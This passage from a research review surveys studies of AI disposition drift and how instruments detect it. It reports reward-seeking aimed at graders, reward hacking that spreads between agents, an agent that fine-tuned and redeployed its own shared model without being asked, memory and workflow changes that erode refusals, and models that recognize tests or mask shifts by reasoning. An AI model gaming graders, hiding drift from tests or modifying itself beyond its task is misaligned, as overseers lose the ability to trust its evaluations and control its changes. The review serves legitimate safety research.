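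*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to separate the two. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, these preferences are reversed. If the copies' behavior then differs in the direction of the grader's supposed preference, the model is sensitive to what it believes the grader wants. The researchers avoided putting these claims in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve them or recognize a test.

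Researchers applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during one reinforcement-learning run, before any safety training. In one test, the model could finish a coding task only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

| Version | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completion, % | When the grader rewards honesty, % | Gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40 | 24 | 16 |
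| Late in the run | 87 | 9 | 78 |

The gap is the most important number. The early version broke fewer promises after reading either set of documents, probably because both sets discuss honesty at length. The gap grew almost fivefold, which is unlikely to be due to chance with about 300 trials in each condition.

Because two versions can't show whether the change was gradual, the group also ran 14 coding evaluations on versions from across the run, using trivial preferences such as single or double quotation marks. On average, later versions sided with the grader more often, although the trend varied between evaluations. When the documents described a conflict between two parties other than the grader, the results changed comparatively little over training, which suggests that the later versions weren't simply more easily influenced by documents.

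In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya at OpenAI found that written reasoning about grading and oversight became more common during one training run, while the rate of misaligned actions in one test showed no significant net change. The run's reward curve would not have distinguished growing competence from growing attention to the grader, and counting misaligned actions might not have revealed the difference either.

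These results come from one run. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Reinforcement learning can also have good effects. Researchers at OpenAI report that training on realistic scenarios that reward beneficial traits improved behavior on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas the training didn't cover.

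### How a trait spreads during training

A simple model from evolutionary biology shows how a trait such as reasoning about the grader could spread. Let p be the share of attempts in which the trait appears, and let s be the advantage in reward that it brings, multiplied by the speed of learning. The replicator equation is then

dp/dt = s · p(1 − p)

The trait spreads slowly when it is rare because training seldom has a chance to reinforce it. If it starts in one attempt in a million and s is constant, the trait stays below 1% for half the time it takes to reach 99%. A test of 100 answers during that period would contain at most one example on average. The trait then goes from 1% to 50% in a quarter of the total time, so the rise looks like a jump to an observer even though the pressure is constant.

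The average reward would barely change as the trait spread. If the trait adds 0.01 to a reward that runs from 0 to 1, the average rises by only 0.01 even when the trait has spread completely, which is easy to miss while the model's other skills are improving.

*Physics of RL*, an exploratory essay on reward-seeking, builds on dynamics of this kind. In its toy model, each attempt can take one of two routes to a good score, with or without reasoning about the grader. Practice improves performance on either route, and both can eventually reach a perfect score. The route that earns more reward at first gets more practice, so an early advantage matters. By the end, the two routes may earn the same reward, so the final score doesn't show which one the model uses.

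What the model learns in one training environment can also carry over to others. A shortcut that works in only one of 100 environments gets practice in about 1% of attempts, whereas reasoning about the grader can be useful in all of them. The essay therefore predicts that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. This prediction assumes that reward-seeking helps on average and carries over at least as well as ordinary skills. One reader objected that the essay's model leaves out the effort of thinking about the grader, which might favor simpler habits.

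Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, aims to replace such arguments with measurements. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The group tested it on several training setups and models. A developer who could identify the pressure behind an unwanted trait could change the training instead of only penalizing the behavior once it appears.

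*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four test environments with deliberately flawed rewards. Language models trained in them learned shortcuts, such as behaving safely only in situations that resembled tests or altering a score they could access. In some cases, the shortcut became more common while normal performance stayed the same or improved. Some shortcuts also became harder to remove once learned.

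The toy model could fit both the o3 and the Olmo results. Less varied training, a smaller advantage or a lower starting rate could each leave reward-seeking rare when a run ends. Researchers would have to measure all three in both runs to find out which, if any, applies.

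## Experiments on agents that change their own memory, tools or weights

A self-evolving agent collects its own lessons as it works and may act on them before anyone has reviewed them, whereas in continual fine-tuning a developer decides what each new version of a model learns from. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes such agents as moving from research prototypes into deployed systems. Most experiments on them keep the model's weights fixed and let stored text accumulate, so the slow variable is a history of past tasks, a set of notes or a collection of tools.

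### How easy successes changed an agent's habits

In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that learns from a history of its own actions and rewards. After each round, a program adds the agent's action and reward to this history, which becomes part of the next prompt. The weights never change, so any change in behavior comes from the history.

The agent could solve each math problem by reasoning alone, which lost it 0.2 units, or by writing and running Python code, which lost it 0.7. A correct answer earned 1.2 units on an easy problem and 5.0 on a hard one. Each round added to the history one easy problem from a set that the base model could reliably solve. The researchers then tested the agent on 157 hard problems.

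The base model was Qwen3-4B, a small open model with four billion parameters. Han and colleagues also trained two versions of it to use code. They trained one with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and the other with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same problem.

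| Easy problems in the history | Tool use, GRPO, % | Accuracy, GRPO, % | Tool use, base, % | Accuracy, base, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.3 | 59.2 | 45.2 | 54.8 |
| 1 | 41.4 | 52.2 | 52.9 | 52.9 |
| 2 | 32.5 | 55.4 | 38.2 | 52.2 |
| 3 | 26.8 | 52.9 | 32.5 | 47.8 |
| 4 | 22.3 | 52.2 | 27.4 | 52.2 |
| 5 | 17.2 | 45.2 | 24.8 | 50.3 |

When its history contained five easy problems, the GRPO model ran code on only 17.2% of the hard problems, and its accuracy on them fell by 14 points. Han and colleagues report that performance on easy problems hardly changed, but give no figures. Monitoring only easy problems would have shown an agent that was working well and getting cheaper to run.

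Accuracy on the hard problems was also slow to reveal the change. Tool use fell by nearly half between the first easy problem and the fourth, while accuracy stayed between 52% and 55%. After a single easy problem, tool use had already dropped by 15.9 points, about four times the standard error of a test this size. Comparing tool use on hard problems with a fixed baseline would have revealed the change almost at once, as long as the tester gave the agent its history along with each problem.

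The reward values may explain part of the result. With a reward of 5.0 units for a hard problem, the GRPO model's lower accuracy reduced its reward by about 0.70 units per problem, while running less code saved only 0.20. But the paper's sample prompt shows a hard problem with a reward of 1.2. With that reward, the lower accuracy would lose it only 0.17 units, so an agent told to maximize its reward would do slightly better by giving up the tool.

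### Whether the agents tipped

The single-agent data look more like a steady decline than the phase transition Han and colleagues describe, in which the agent's behavior flips from one state to another. If tool use in the GRPO model fell by 21% of its current value with each easy problem, it would go from 57.3% to about 45%, 36%, 28%, 22% and 18%, which is close to what the researchers measured. The GRPO model's largest drop came with the first easy problem, and the largest drops in the other two Qwen models came with the second, although the researchers place the sharpest drop between the second and third.

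The mathematical kinds of tipping involve a resting point that loses its stability or that the system can no longer follow. This experiment didn't test for either, but researchers could do so by filling the history with hard problems afterwards and checking whether tool use recovers. Deleting the history would restore the original behavior because the weights haven't changed, but it wouldn't reverse drift in the weights themselves.

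In a second experiment, the researchers wrote a threshold into the rules. Eight agents built on a larger model, Qwen3-8B, decided in each of three rounds whether to collude. If enough of them did, their capital grew by 20%. If too few did, the colluders lost 20% and the others kept what they had. With a threshold of four agents, the initial collusion rate was 76.8% for the base model, 57.1% after DPO training against collusion and 35.7% after GRPO training.

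Whether collusion then grew or shrank depended mainly on the threshold, the number of colluders needed for success. When two or four were enough, early successes led more agents to collude. In one run with the GRPO model, the number of colluders rose from five to seven to all eight. When the threshold was six or eight, early failures made agents less likely to collude, and collusion often fell almost to zero. "Collusion" is a strong word for this behavior, because the sample prompt asks each agent whether to invest in a shared pool, and a successful investment raises everyone's capital.

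Han and colleagues' third experiment partly contradicts their conclusion that current training methods offer limited protection. Eight agents bargained for six rounds over a number, such as a city's night-time noise limit, with some assigned to push it up and the rest to push it down. The base Qwen3-4B and GPT-4.1-mini increasingly made proposals that went against their own side. The DPO-trained version rarely did so in any round.

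### Changes through weights, memory, tools and workflow

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) looked for harm from changes to an agent's model, memory, tools and workflow. They use "misevolution" to mean self-directed change that goes wrong without an attacker or deliberately harmful training data.

Researchers trained two seven-billion-parameter models for 200 steps with Absolute-Zero, a method in which a model invents coding problems and trains itself by solving them. They tested the models on harmful requests every ten steps, and the share of safe responses trended downward throughout. Extra safety training afterwards raised one model's share only from 59.5% to 62.75%, which was still below its level before the self-training.

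Memory had a larger effect. A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a far bigger model, worked through a set of software problems three times and saved strategies from its attempts as notes. Without the notes, it refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. With the notes in its context, it refused 54.4%, and the attack success rate rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining quarter of cases, the agent didn't refuse but the attack still failed. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references instead of rules raised refusals to 66.9%. The comparison doesn't show whether the content of the notes reduced refusals or whether any long text about programming would have had the same effect.

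Shao and colleagues also followed a customer-service agent for 100 rounds. It behaved safely until round 60, then suddenly began to fail the tests. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating for it, and from then on it associated refunds with good ratings. Each test had only ten questions, so one answer moved the score by ten points, but the logs support this explanation for the failures. A single test at round 50 would have rated the agent safe shortly before its behavior changed.

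In a further test of 40 cases, the researchers wrote histories in which a harmful shortcut had always been rewarded. Several leading models took the shortcut more than 60% of the time, but none did without the memory. In one case, a medical agent whose history showed good ratings for reassuring users told a user with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. These results show how easily a bad history can mislead an agent, but not how often ordinary use would produce such a history.

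To test how agents create and reuse tools, the researchers gave each agent two similar tasks. For example, an agent might write a tool for unpacking an archive in the first task, then use it in the second on an archive that could contain a malicious file path. On average, agents handled the second task unsafely in 65.5% of the 25 cases, with a range of 56% to 76% depending on the model. In another test, the researchers hid malicious code in public software projects and asked six models to turn the projects into tools. No model refused more than 7.3% of the 371 samples, although an explicit instruction to check for safety raised the refusal rate to about 69% for two models. Both tests show how a single mistake can enter the slow loop when an agent saves a flawed tool and reuses it, but neither follows an agent over time.

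In the workflow experiment, an automatic optimizer revised a coding agent's procedure 20 times, and the researchers kept the version that did best on ordinary programming problems. The agent's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The new procedure, which looked harmless, just wrote three drafts and combined them into one answer. The combining step favored detailed drafts, and for a harmful request the most detailed draft could also be the most dangerous. Adding a safety instruction to the combining step raised the refusal rate only to 13.1%.

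*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from a separate group, also concludes that current designs have inherent limitations and need more principled safeguards.

### The effect of luck and task order

An agent that learns from its own history can turn out differently each time. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this variation by running two memory methods three times each on web-browsing tasks. On WebArena, a collection of 812 such tasks, an agent succeeded 54.8% of the time without memory and 56.3% of the time with ReasoningBank, a method that stores lessons from successes and failures. The difference could easily be due to chance.

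That result came from running the tasks in their usual order, which happens to start with easier ones. When Ye and colleagues shuffled the order, the agent with ReasoningBank did on average 4.5 points worse than the agent without memory. The same model could therefore build a helpful or a harmful memory from the same tasks, depending on their order.

Memory also tended to increase the differences between runs. The standard deviation rose in 17 of 24 comparisons, and on one group of tasks the gap between the best and worst runs grew from 4.4 points to 7.8. Three runs give only a rough estimate of spread, and both methods share their baseline runs, so the count of 17 is weaker evidence than it looks.

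The agents' notes contain a possible explanation for the differences. Some tasks required the agent to find the travel distance between two places. When the map website didn't load, the agent estimated the distance with the haversine formula, which gives the shortest distance over the surface of a sphere and ignores roads. Sometimes the estimate was close enough to pass. The agent saved this method as a lesson, and the earlier it did so, the more often it retrieved the method in later tasks. This happened even though the researchers had told the memory system whether each attempt really passed. Giving the memory system scoring rules, error messages and clearer instructions recovered 31% of the performance lost to shuffling.

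If copies of an agent drift apart like this, alarm limits based on one copy may not suit another. The differences between runs also help show which results in other experiments could be noise. The 45-point fall in refusals that Shao and colleagues measured is far too large to be noise of this kind. Han and colleagues conclude that their trained models ended up worse than the base model, but noise could explain the final gaps in accuracy, which were only one and five points, each from a single set of 157 problems.

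### An agent that replaced its own model

In these experiments, the researchers gave the agent a way to change itself. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (September 2026) describes an agent that found one on its own. Irregular, an AI security company, used one copy of an open model in an application that translated plain requests into an invented query language, and another copy in a coding agent that maintained the application.

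At first the application got every test query wrong. Irregular told the agent that users were receiving incorrect outputs and asked it to fix the problem, without asking it to train or replace anything. The agent had access to the application's code, the model's weights, training tools and the system for deploying a new model. It traced the fault to the model that it shared with the application, fine-tuned that model and deployed the new version. Both the application and future copies of the agent then ran on the new version.

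Agents were more likely to propose fine-tuning when they had access to weights and training tools, and less likely when there was a clear fix in the application's code. Capable models proposed it even without hints in the task, but they were less reliable at completing the whole update than at proposing it.

Fine-tuning was a sensible repair here because no model could already know an invented language, but it also changed the model in dangerous ways. Irregular showed that an updated model could learn sensitive information and reproduce it later without access to the source. In another demonstration, the agent's fine-tuning removed a refusal the model had learned. Such changes affect every service that uses the shared model.

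The weights changed during one routine maintenance task, so a safety test tied to a developer's release schedule would not have run.

### Goals in the course of a long task

An agent can also depart from its goal within one long task, as its context fills up. In the stock-trading test mentioned earlier, from *Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025), agents managed a fund for 30 simulated quarters. They received news articles and emails from stakeholders that favored a competing goal but contained no instruction to adopt it. The drift score is the share of the budget that an agent invests in line with its goal without this pressure, minus the share it invests that way under pressure. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2.

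When the goal was stated plainly, agents told to maximize profit scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and agents told to minimize emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Stating the goal more forcefully reduced drift in every model. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. In another version, agents pursued profit temporarily before returning to the goal of cutting emissions. The longer this phase lasted, the more they drifted, partly because they failed to sell the stocks they had bought during it.

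Those models were from 2024. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the pressure test on newer models and found almost no drift over 30 steps. They then gave each model the record of a run in which the older GPT-4o-mini had drifted, and had it continue the run for ten more steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had resisted the pressure on their own, generally kept drifting. Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the assigned goal. In a harder version with a change of goals, only GPT-5.1 always recovered fully. Several others invested new money correctly but kept the unsuitable stocks they had inherited.

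The pressure experiment used only one inherited record, and most models recovered in a similar test with a hospital emergency room scenario. Still, a developer who upgrades an agent's model but keeps its history has good reason to test the new model with that history, because a test with an empty context could miss the problem.

Drift can lead toward behavior that most people would not call worse. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave coding agents a rule to follow through 12 tasks, while comments in the code contained arguments against it. One rule told the agent to save time by reusing a stored login check instead of repeating it before sensitive operations. GPT-5 mini followed this rule at first, but under pressure from comments about security, its violation rate reached 100% by step 9. When the rule favored security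 and the comments favored speed, it hardly drifted.

The direction of drift depended on the model. Grok Code Fast 1 moved away from a privacy rule when comments argued that the raw data were more useful. Each experiment had only ten runs. The agents also met more persuasive comments as they went on, so the results don't separate the effect of time from that of accumulated pressure. In either case, seeing an agent follow its rule on the first task is weak evidence that it will still do so on the ninth.

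### Drift that levels off

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Drift No More?* that drift within a conversation need not keep growing. They measured how far a model's next-word predictions diverged from those of a reference model, GPT-4.1. In one task, the model had to keep rewriting a passage in a formal style while a user made increasingly conflicting requests, such as adding a personal anecdote. Over eight turns, the divergence rose and fell without a lasting increase.

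They then fitted a line to the change from one turn to the next:

Dₜ₊₁ − Dₜ = a + b · Dₜ + noise

where D is the divergence. A negative b means that large values tend to fall and small ones tend to rise, so the divergence should settle near −a/b. All the fitted values of b were negative, which Dongre and colleagues interpret as a restoring force.

A negative slope is weak evidence for such a force, however. If D were pure noise around a fixed average, with no connection between one turn and the next, a lower value would usually follow an unusually high one, and b would be −1. Three of the six fits gave slopes between −0.96 and −1.05. Another, for Llama-3.1-8B with reminders of its instructions, gave −2.44. Taken literally, that means each deviation changes sign and becomes 1.44 times as large at every turn, so D would move further from its average instead of settling.

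Eight turns are also too few to rule out slow drift. In the fit for Llama-3.1-70B, the noise had a standard deviation of about 4.3. If the divergence had risen by 0.5 per turn, it would have risen by 3.5 over the conversation, which is less than one standard deviation.

In simulated conversations with airline and shop assistants, giving the model two reminders of its goal reduced average divergence by 6% to 12%, and a judge model rated its replies as better aligned with the goal. But reminders didn't help everywhere. In the rewriting task, the estimated level at which Llama-3.1-70B's divergence settles rose slightly with reminders, from 14.8 to 15.7.

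These results are compatible with those of Han and colleagues. In the mathematics experiment, the agent earned a reward for skipping the tool on every easy problem, whereas Dongre and colleagues gave their models no reward for departing from the instructions. Dongre and colleagues also distinguish losing track of a conversation from a change in values, and they measured only the first.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

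Agents that share their work can change one another's behavior within a few rounds. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to get around the test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the faulty test. Most of the 17 experiments used a single OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

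When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that kept a shared record of everyone's code, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. When an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, the share fell to 34% (59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheats in the record).

Vaid next built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbors without any labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. Copying may not explain all of this, because in a separate experiment 14% of agents cheated after seeing only honest teammates fail. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the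 share that cheated was 12% after three rounds instead of 30%.

The model's weights were fixed throughout. The shared work changed, but slowly compared with an agent's own steps, because it updated only between rounds. Four rounds were still enough for a large change, and four measurements are too few to estimate a baseline for a control chart. Testing agents one at a time would also have missed the problem, since they seldom cheated alone.

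Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, but agents could also start cheating on their own. In teams whose record was still empty, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, largely because one sentence in their instructions stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Cheating also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

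How long the cheating habit lasted depended on what carried over to the next problem. When agents moved to another problem in the same conversation, with no teammates' code to copy, the cheating rate was 70% among those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32% among the rest. When a new agent took over and received only its predecessor's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. When the networks moved to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

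## Tests of whether instruments register a shift in disposition

In the experiments on training and memory, researchers mostly compared scores from before and after a change. The test that produced those scores may miss a real shift or suggest one that never happened. To find out, researchers have to change a model by a known amount and see whether the test detects it.

In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Jerry Kaplan of Stanford University tested whether an instrument registers a shift in disposition. The procedure is modeled on how technicians check a laboratory scale, by weighing the same object twice and then weighing objects of known mass.

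### Changing a model by a known amount

Kaplan used two small open models: Qwen3.5-9B, which can write out its reasoning before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has no separate reasoning phase. Kaplan fine-tuned copies of both on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of answers that were subtly harmful, from none to all. Copies of the same model trained on the same questions for the same length of time, so they differed only in the harmful share, or dose.

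The copy trained only on correct answers served as the reference. Comparison with the unmodified model would have been misleading, because with reasoning off, Qwen's refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 31 percentage points after training on correct medical advice alone.

Three batteries of questions measured the effect. The first tests self-interest by checking whether the model turns down resources, access or independence that its task doesn't require. The second tests whether it accepts that its operator may stop or modify it. The third is 35 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard public benchmark. A separate language model labels each answer as aligned or not, and hedged answers count as not aligned.

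The first two batteries have 30 questions each, and each question comes in six wordings. Kaplan pairs each answer with another copy's answer to the same wording, so differences in difficulty between questions cancel out. Because the six wordings of a question tend to draw similar answers, the analysis treats the 30 questions, rather than the 180 wordings, as independent. Ignoring this similarity would have understated the variance by a factor of three in some comparisons.

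### The smallest shift the test can detect

Each copy answered every question twice. The two sets of answers should differ only by chance, so Kaplan used them as a null test. The two self-interest scores typically differed by about three points. The difference was statistically significant in 2 of 40 cases, the number expected by chance at the 5% level.

Kaplan also measured where the noise came from. When 600 answers were labeled a second time, 98.5% got the same label. On self-interest, the labeling model accounted for 2% to 16% of the noise, and most of the rest came from randomness in the answers. Adding questions would therefore improve the test more than using a better labeling model.

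The smallest shift that the test detects 80% of the time is 2.8 standard errors. On self-interest, this was about three points for Qwen with its reasoning on, because nearly all its answers were aligned and so varied little. For Qwen with its reasoning off, and for Llama, it was between 6.5 and 11 points. Halving these figures would take four times as many questions. With the 35 harmful requests, the smallest detectable shift was 11 to 23 points, so the battery would probably have missed the 5.2-point fall in refusal rate over a year in the earlier example.

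Many published misalignment rates for open models are below 1%. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent answers from each model. Some evaluations use only eight questions, and repeating those questions thousands of times doesn't make the answers independent.

### Reasoning that masked the shift

The table shows how far the self-interest score moved from the reference, in percentage points. The last column gives an internal reading for power-seeking, as a percentage of the shift at the highest dose. This reading comes from Qwen's activations, the numbers a network computes while processing text.

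| Harmful share of training answers | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama | Internal reading, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not tested | 20% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not tested | 49% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 | 71% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 | 94% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 | 100% |

With reasoning on, the trained copies of Qwen didn't measurably change their answers until 90% of their training answers were harmful. With reasoning off, the same copies' answers changed steadily as that share rose, and so did the internal readings. When 75% of the training answers were harmful, the model gave harmful answers to 2% of new medical questions with reasoning on and to 42% with it off.

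Kaplan also calculated how large a shift each negative result could have missed. For the 75% copy with reasoning on, a 90% confidence interval rules out a self-interest shift of more than about three points. For the 25% copy with reasoning off, the 4.7-point decline wasn't significant either, but the true decline could have been as large as nine points.

A small amount of reasoning masked most of the shift. In a separate run at the 75% dose, the score was 21 points below the reference when the model did not reason and 5 points below after 256 tokens of reasoning. The model usually hit that limit before finishing. Replacing the reasoning with 256 tokens of dots seemed to remove about a third of the shift, but that result is uncertain.

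Kaplan suggests three explanations. The training answers contained no reasoning, so the training may have mainly changed how the model answers without reasoning. Reasoning may also restore the effects of the original safety training. And because reasoning pushes every copy's score close to 100%, differences between copies are harder to detect.

The third explanation can't account for the whole effect. Without reasoning, the 75% dose cut the odds of an aligned answer from about 7:1 to about 1.3:1. The same proportional cut with reasoning on would have lowered the score from 96.6% to about 84%, but it fell by only about one point. The model also didn't seem to reach a bad conclusion in its reasoning and then give a good answer, a pattern that appeared in under 2% of the replies Kaplan checked.

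Here reasoning, which is part of the fast loop, compensated for a shift in the weights, the slow variable. Operators often shorten reasoning or switch it off to save money. A model could therefore pass its safety tests and then behave much worse after that change, without further training. It is unknown whether reasoning masks the shift over as wide a range of doses in larger models.

### Shifts that an overall score misses

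Before the main experiments, Kaplan tried a broader battery of 47 questions, each worded six ways, covering seven dispositions. After Qwen was trained only on harmful advice, its overall share of aligned answers fell by 2.6 points, well within the noise, but its self-interest score fell by about 18 points and its oversight score by about 16.

Those two dispositions have roughly 25 of the 282 wordings each, so they could lower the overall score by only about three points. The overall score's confidence interval suggests that it could reliably detect only shifts of about eight points or more. Scoring each disposition separately avoids this dilution.

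Kaplan then wrote new questions for the two dispositions, because a result chosen for its size tends to shrink when measured again. Self-interest fell 12 points on the new questions.

A test can also miss a shift because of its format. The main experiments used only chat questions. Kaplan cites MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who gave a misaligned model further safety training on chat prompts. The model then looked aligned in chat tests but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

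### Finding a disposition in the activations

Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 as a way to read character traits from a model's activations. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method needs only a plain-language description of a trait. The persona vector is the difference between the model's average activations on responses that show the trait and on responses that don't. Researchers can then track how far a model moves in that direction during training.

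*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tracks seven traits to detect emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task, such as giving bad medical advice, makes a model misbehave in unrelated conversations. The traits are honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence.

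For each trait, they gave the starting model five instructions that express it and five that contradict it, each with the same 30 questions. If h⁺ and h⁻ are the average activations for the two groups at one layer of the network, the trait's direction is

d = (h⁺ − h⁻) / ‖h⁺ − h⁻‖

At each checkpoint k during training, they run 115 neutral prompts through the model and average the activations to get h(k). The movement along the trait's direction is then

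Δs(k) = (h(k) − h(0)) · d

The directions come from the starting model and stay the same, so the baseline is fixed. For each language model, the group fits a separate statistical model on training runs with known effects, and uses it to convert the seven movements into a predicted rate of misaligned answers. The monitor raises an alarm when that rate exceeds 6%.

The group tested the monitor on four models and three new datasets. The monitor missed 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms on 5 of 251 safe ones. A comparable monitor that used a single persona vector, for "evil", missed 8 dangerous checkpoints and raised 64 false alarms. A monitor that used only the training loss missed almost half of the dangerous checkpoints.

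### How early the internal readings changed

The seven-trait monitor gave almost no advance warning. Nghiem and colleagues checked their models every ten training steps, and in 24 runs the measured rate of misaligned answers passed 6%. The monitor's alarm came before that point in four runs, at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterwards in four. On average, it came 0.4 training steps early. The group therefore recommends the monitor mainly as a quick way to decide when to run a full behavioral test. The persona-vector monitor flagged a quarter of safe checkpoints, so an early alarm from it would be hard to trust.

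In Kaplan's results, when Qwen reasoned before answering, its internal readings had moved halfway by the 50% dose, but its answers changed only at 90%. The internal readings therefore seem to provide a much earlier warning in that setting. With reasoning off, answers and internal readings moved together, so an evaluator without access to the activations could get much of the same information by switching reasoning off.

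### Readings that also respond to harmless training

Training Qwen on correct medical advice shifted its power-seeking reading, although it didn't make the model's behavior more self-interested. The additional shift from harmful advice was only about half as large. An alarm threshold on that reading alone could easily have flagged the harmless copy. Two copies trained on the same data from different random starting points also differed by up to about 20% of the full shift on some traits, so Kaplan warns against error bars that reflect only the choice of prompts.

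Using several traits together helps a monitor distinguish harmful shifts from harmless ones. Nghiem and colleagues trained models on matched pairs of harmful and harmless answers to the same questions about extreme sports. In their Llama model, the harmless answers moved the trait readings 72% as far as the harmful ones, but the predicted rate of misaligned answers was only 21% as high because the pattern across the seven traits differed. Across all four models, the monitor missed 6.2% of dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms on 0.9% of safe ones.

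However, the monitor needs examples to learn which patterns are dangerous. When the group removed all the harmful-advice and extreme-sports data from calibration, few or no dangerous examples remained for three of the four models, and the monitors for those models missed every dangerous checkpoint in the test. This is a serious weakness for detecting slow drift, which may take a form that nobody has produced on purpose.

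### Whether a direction keeps its meaning

A fixed direction is useful only while it corresponds to the same trait. It probably does over a short training run. Kaplan cites a finding by Galichin and colleagues (2026) that fine-tuning mostly changes how strongly a model uses its existing features and doesn't create new ones.

Over many updates, the total drift depends on whether small changes cancel or add up. Suppose each of 50 updates turns the true direction for honesty by two degrees. If the turns are unrelated to one another, the total is only about 14 degrees, and a reading along the old direction still captures 97% of any movement in honesty. If all the turns go the same way, the total is 100 degrees, and the old reading would show a small change with the wrong sign.

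Nghiem and colleagues had to recalibrate the alarm for longer training runs, using a long harmless run and the number of training steps. For models that were already misaligned when training began, an alarm calibrated on a clean model failed, and recalibration didn't make it reliable. This second case is closer to long drift, because a model that has drifted for a year may also be misaligned when its next update begins. The alarm may have failed because the relationship between movement along the directions and misbehavior had changed, rather than because the directions had lost their meaning.

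Steering could help distinguish these possibilities. Researchers would add the old direction to the new model's activations and check whether its behavior still changes as expected. The group already used steering on the starting models to choose which layer to read.

Deriving new directions from every version would keep them current but would replace the fixed baseline with a rolling one. It could also make the alarm limit less reliable. When the group only reworded the instructions that define the traits and kept the same limit, the monitor missed 8.8% of dangerous checkpoints, up from 1.8%.

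### Translating activations into text

Trait directions measure only the traits that someone thought to include. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a more open-ended method. It trains two copies of a language model together, one to describe an activation in words and the other to reconstruct the activation from that description. The training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward truthful descriptions, but the descriptions became more informative as training went on. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) uses another technique to identify concepts that a model is ready to put into words but may leave out of its output.

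Anthropic's interpretability team is concerned that written reasoning will become less informative as models grow more capable. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A monitor that reads only written reasoning can therefore become less sensitive with a new model version, even if the monitor itself is unchanged. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops.

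A translator trained on one version of a model might describe a later version badly. A rising reconstruction error would be one sign of this, but a low error wouldn't prove that the descriptions are accurate.

### Models that recognize tests

Behavioral tests are also limited because a model may act differently when it recognizes one. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests because it had become much better at recognizing them. When researchers partly suppressed the internal signal for this recognition, its misalignment rate rose to about 8%. An apparent improvement between versions can therefore come from better test recognition. Kaplan's questions also looked like tests, but answers to the self-interest questions that looked most like tests shifted at least as much as answers to the others. This gives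 some reassurance that such questions can detect accidental drift, but not that they can detect a change the model hides on purpose.

### Instruments tried on gradual drift

Each copy in Kaplan's series of doses started from the same original model and went through one fine-tuning run, so the series is a set of before-and-after comparisons, although it resembles gradual drift. The audit of Claude Opus 4.6 that used activation-to-text translation examined one model before its release.

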